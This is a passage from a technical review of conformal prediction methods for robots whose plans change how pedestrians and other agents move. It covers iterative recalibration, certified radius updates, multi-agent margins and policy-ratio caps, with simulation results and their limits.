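To dampen such swings, Binny and Dixit average each new threshold with the old one. With a weight of 0.8 on the new threshold, the threshold in the same example goes from 0.6 m to 0.42 m, then 0.56 m, then 0.46 m, and converges. Averaging cannot help if the slope is above 1, because every step then moves the threshold further away in the same direction.

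### Simulations with two and three reacting vehicles

Binny and Dixit test the method on simulated vehicles that cross a circle to roughly opposite points while avoiding one another. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle uses conformal regions, and the permitted miss rate is 15%. In the three-vehicle test, all three use them, and the rate is 10%. One-time calibration uses 1,000 trajectories, while the iterative versions use 250 in each of four rounds. One of the iterative versions also retrains the predictor every round.

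| Vehicles and method | Forecasts missed | Collisions | Runs that reached the goal safely in time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no regions | – | 43% | 57% | 6.1 s |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Two, recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.7 s |
| Two, recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% | 6.8 s |
| Three, no regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
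| Three, recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
| Three, recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% | 11.9 s |

With two vehicles, one-time calibration was far too cautious. It caused no collisions, but 9.5% of runs failed to reach the goal within 30 seconds, some because the vehicles deadlocked. A likely reason is that the calibration data came from vehicles without regions, which often got so close that they had to swerve.

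With three vehicles and one-time calibration, four times as many forecasts failed as permitted. Near-term forecasts failed too. In the first round of the recalibrated version, which is calibrated in nearly the same way, 34.7% of cases had failures in the one-step-ahead forecasts, on which closed-loop safety depends. Collisions were still rare, since a vehicle can leave its forecast region without heading towards another vehicle.

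Recalibration without retraining brought the three-vehicle miss rate down to 11.0%, slightly above the target, but the rate had not settled. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, the thresholds began to swing again, with larger swings when there was less averaging. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. A rule that stops the process when the thresholds change little can therefore end it during a temporary slowdown. Retraining worked better, probably because it also adapted the forecasts to the new behaviour.

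The guarantee applies only at the fixed point, so running the earlier rounds on a real pavement could endanger people. In simulation, the retrained version for three vehicles missed 71% of forecasts in its first round and had a collision rate of 5.8%. With two vehicles, recalibration alone gave a collision rate of zero in the first round and 6.5% in the second, after the regions had shrunk too far.

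### Certifying each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues raise the same objection to Huang and co-workers' similar method for crowd navigation, whose guarantee also holds only after convergence. Their own method certifies every new plan before the robot uses it.

They assume that a small change of plan causes only a small change in people's walks. Take one pedestrian with fixed intentions and let the robot follow first the inputs u and then the inputs u′. A constant G limits how far apart the two resulting walks can be:

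max over t of ‖Yₜ(u′) − Yₜ(u)‖ ≤ G · max over t of ‖u′ₜ − uₜ‖.

The score is the largest forecast error along the walk, so it changes by at most the same amount. If q is the threshold measured under the old plan, q plus the right-hand side is a valid radius for the new plan.

But the new plan depends on the new radius r′, so the designer cannot compute this sum directly. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore also assume that changing the radius by one metre changes the planned inputs by at most L. The product κ = G·L then limits how much the errors can grow for each metre by which the radius changes. With r as the old radius, it is enough that

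r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q is at most r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

If q is larger than r, the smallest solution is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which exists only when κ is below 1.

For example, let the old radius be 2 m, the measured threshold 0.7 m and κ = 0.25. The new radius is (0.7 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.96 m, whereas simple recalibration would give 0.7 m. If people react as strongly as κ allows, errors grow by 25 cm for every metre the region shrinks. A radius of 0.7 m is then too small, because the required radius rises to 1.03 m, while a radius of 0.96 m is exactly the size required.

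The robot then records missions under the new plan and repeats the calculation. If the measured threshold stays at 0.7 m, the next radius is 0.75 m. A larger κ makes the steps smaller. With κ = 0.6, the first step would have gone only to 1.19 m.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges to a fixed point if κ is below 1/3, up to an error that depends on the sampling noise. Their proof allows for the worst case in both directions. If the measured thresholds were exact and the radius started above the fixed point, any κ below 1 would be enough. The radius would then never drop below the fixed point, because the rule allows for the strongest possible reaction, and its distance from the fixed point would be multiplied by at most 2κ/(1 + κ) each round.

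### A car and a pedestrian, and six drones

The first test simulates a car and a pedestrian for five seconds. The pedestrian moves away from the car at a speed of up to 1 m/s that depends on the distance between them, but the predictor does not account for this reaction. Each round uses 1,000 missions, and the target is 90% coverage.

The certified radius shrank over the rounds and settled near 0.78 m, while coverage stayed at the target throughout. With simple recalibration, coverage was almost zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius stabilised. Two versions with a fixed calibration used a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero. Coverage fell so low because the random part of the walk is small, so nearly all pedestrians react in the same way and a region too small for one is too small for almost all of them.

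This simulation is good evidence that reactions can invalidate a calibration, but weaker evidence about collisions, because the simulated pedestrian always retreats from the car. When it leaves the region, it is often moving to a safer place.

In the second test, one drone flew among five others whose learned policies avoid collisions. The certified radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one round and to about 1.0 m after five, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. With one-time calibration, the radius stayed at 1.3 m. The certified method kept coverage above 90%, but no method had a collision, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to fly among cautious neighbours, so their behaviour changed little when the radius changed.

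The drone test used κ = 0.6, for which the convergence theorem gives no guarantee. In the calculation for exact thresholds, the distance to the fixed point shrinks by at least a quarter in each round, which explains why the test could still converge.

The study also takes the largest of the five drones' thresholds to cover all five together. By Boole's inequality, this guarantees only 50% joint coverage rather than the intended 90%, because each drone may leave its region in 10% of missions. The actual coverage was higher because the method uses a cautious formula based on Hoeffding's inequality. With 200 missions per round, this formula selects the 198th smallest score, which a new mission exceeds only about 1.5% of the time. Using the largest error over all five drones as a single score would have given the intended guarantee.

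### What the certificate needs to know

The constant G is hard to obtain. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it from limits on how strongly each step depends on the previous one, but its value grows exponentially with mission length. For their car and pedestrian, the formula gives a G of about 190, even if the two always stay 0.8 m apart. This means that changing the car's speed by 0.1 m/s could move the pedestrian by up to 19 m within five seconds. The planner would have to change the car's speed by less than about 5 mm/s for each extra metre of radius to keep κ below 1.

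They suggest estimating the constants instead, by computing plans for a range of radii and measuring how much the pedestrians' walks differ. This adds a failure probability for the estimate. A simulator can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions against two plans, but a recording of a real crossing shows the reaction to only one.

Some reactions have no finite G. If a pedestrian crosses whenever the robot is slower than 1 m/s and waits otherwise, a tiny change in the robot's speed near 1 m/s can shift the pedestrian's path by metres. The robot's planned path can jump in the same way when the planner switches from passing on the left to passing on the right. If pedestrians have different speed thresholds, a small change in speed might alter only a few people's decisions. A limit on the share of people who change their behaviour would then be more useful than a limit on how much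 each person's behaviour changes.

The method also needs a safe starting radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any permitted plan, but on a narrow pavement such a radius may rule out every plan.

Each plan is open-loop, so the robot cannot replan or brake when a pedestrian does something unexpected. The drone recomputes its actions at every step, but it avoids the positions originally forecast for the others, not their observed positions.

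Every round needs a new certificate, so β must be very small, as in a series of scenario programs. With β = 10⁻⁶ and a 10% tolerance, the method's formula requires at least 691 missions per round, whereas the exact binomial condition would require only 132.

### Barrier functions and teams of robots

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same update rule to errors in a learned model of the robot's own motion. The controller must keep a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states, from falling too quickly. It adds a margin for the model error, but changing the margin changes the robot's motion and therefore the model errors.

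In the paper's simplest example, a controller calibrated once, entirely on safe runs, always fails. The position x has to stay at or above zero. The model assumes that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so x moves in the opposite direction. A constant negative input pushes x upwards, so every calibration run is safe. With the paper's numbers, these runs give a 90% bound of about 1.34 on the model error. To allow for this error, the barrier controller then applies a positive input, which would push x away from zero if the model were correct. Instead, it pushes x below zero from every starting point. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but conformal calibration alone does not detect it.

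In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%, the error bound covered 66.8% of runs after one-time calibration, 87.2% with simple recalibration and 99.8% with certified updates. Here too, none of the controllers hit an obstacle, even the two with coverage below the target. This version does not require a safe starting margin, but without one, the first round has no guarantee.

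*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends certified updates to teams whose members affect one another's errors. Errors within one mission are dependent, so each mission provides a single score for each class of robot, such as ground or aerial. The designer can allow some robots to fail. If four of five robots must track a target accurately, the score is the fourth smallest of their five errors. Each class has its own margin, and changing any margin can affect the errors of every class, so the update accounts for all the changes together. If no set of margins satisfies the conditions, the team returns to its initial margins, which must be safe. The method uses the exact binomial condition, so 29 missions are enough to certify a 10% tolerance with 95% confidence.

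### Scores that no plan can change

A designer can also make the score independent of the robot's policy by using the largest error that any permitted controller could encounter in a given environment. If this score is within the threshold, so is the error under every permitted controller. The designer can then use the threshold to choose the controller, because the choice does not affect the scores.

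Mei and co-workers use this idea in *Perceive with Confidence* for robots that detect obstacles with a learned vision system. A new planner takes the robot through different viewpoints, where the vision system may make different mistakes, so the calibration has to cover every viewpoint the robot might reach. Binny and Dixit point out that the guarantee is limited to static environments and requires a sampling-based planner. Because furniture does not react to the robot, a designer can examine the same room from every viewpoint. Doing the same for pedestrians would require observing how the same person reacts to every possible plan, which is again possible only in a simulator.

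A worst-case score also makes the region larger. If the robot can choose among 50 plans with independent errors, the 0.49 m radius from the earlier Gaussian example must grow to 0.74 m. If a person's error is the same under every plan, the region stays the same size, but in that case the controller causes no shift to correct.

Another option is to calibrate separately for each small region of robot and pedestrian positions. If people react mainly to where the robot is now, errors within a region should depend little on the controller that brought the robot there. Wang, Gao and Yin take this approach in a 2025 conformal tube MPC method. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the data needed grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The positions of one robot and one pedestrian have four coordinates. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions, which need at least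 190,000 samples for a 5% miss rate. Including both velocities raises this to 1.9 billion. Changing the controller can also change which positions occur within a region, so some of the shift remains.

### Limiting how far a new policy can move

When a robot chooses its plans at random, the designer knows exactly how a new policy changes the probability of each plan. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far a new policy may depart from one that is known to be safe. They limit the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. With safe policy π₀, new policy π and cap b, the robot chooses plan a in situation s with probability proportional to

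min( π(a|s), b·π₀(a|s) ).

A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy. Suppose the safe policy passes in front of a pedestrian 10% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time. Passing in front fails 10% of the time, and passing behind fails 1% of the time. The safe policy then fails in 1.9% of missions and the new one in 6.4%. With a cap of b = 3.2, the robot passes in front 44% of the time and fails in exactly 5% of missions.

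The designer does not know these failure rates but can estimate them by weighting missions run under the safe policy with likelihood ratios, as in weighted calibration. The method starts with the smallest cap and increases it until the estimated risk, including a worst-case allowance for the next mission, would exceed the tolerance. The order matters because the risk need not rise steadily with the cap. Picking the most ambitious policy that looked safe would favour policies whose risk had been underestimated.

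The resulting guarantee is marginal and contains an extra term for how sensitive the cap is to single recordings. If exchanging one recording changes the cap by 2% on average, the bound for a 5% target becomes 6.9%. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover.

For a delivery robot, a whole mission plan can count as one action and the scene at the start as the situation. The method then accounts for pedestrians' reactions to the plan, because those reactions are part of the recorded outcome. As with weighted calibration, the safe policy has to try each kind of plan occasionally. The method cannot be used with ordinary predictive control, because such controllers do not choose their plans at random.

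Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a bound that holds for the chosen policy and not only on average. They estimate the risk of every policy in a finite set of candidates, simulate how far these estimates could fall below the true risks, and add the largest likely shortfall to each estimate. This margin covers all the candidates at once, so choosing among them does not weaken the guarantee. The robot may use any candidate whose adjusted estimate is within the tolerance, or a known safe policy if there is none. However, the proof applies only as the number of rounds grows without limit, so it gives no definite bound for a robot's first hundred missions.

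Prinster and colleagues test their method on medical question answering, data collection for regression models and the design of artificial sequences. In the sequence design task, more than 80% of proposals eventually broke the constraint when there was no cap. Guo and colleagues use tasks such as diagnosing breast cancer. There, their method for controlling average risk kept the rate of missed cancers below the 4% target from the start, while the alternatives needed more data. None of these tests includes other agents that react.

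Both papers also assume that the mix of situations stays the same and that a given plan in a given situation always has the same distribution of outcomes. The second assumption may fail when pedestrians meet a robot every day. Once they learn that it always gives way, they may start to walk in front of it without looking, and missions recorded in the first week would no longer show how people respond to the same plan.
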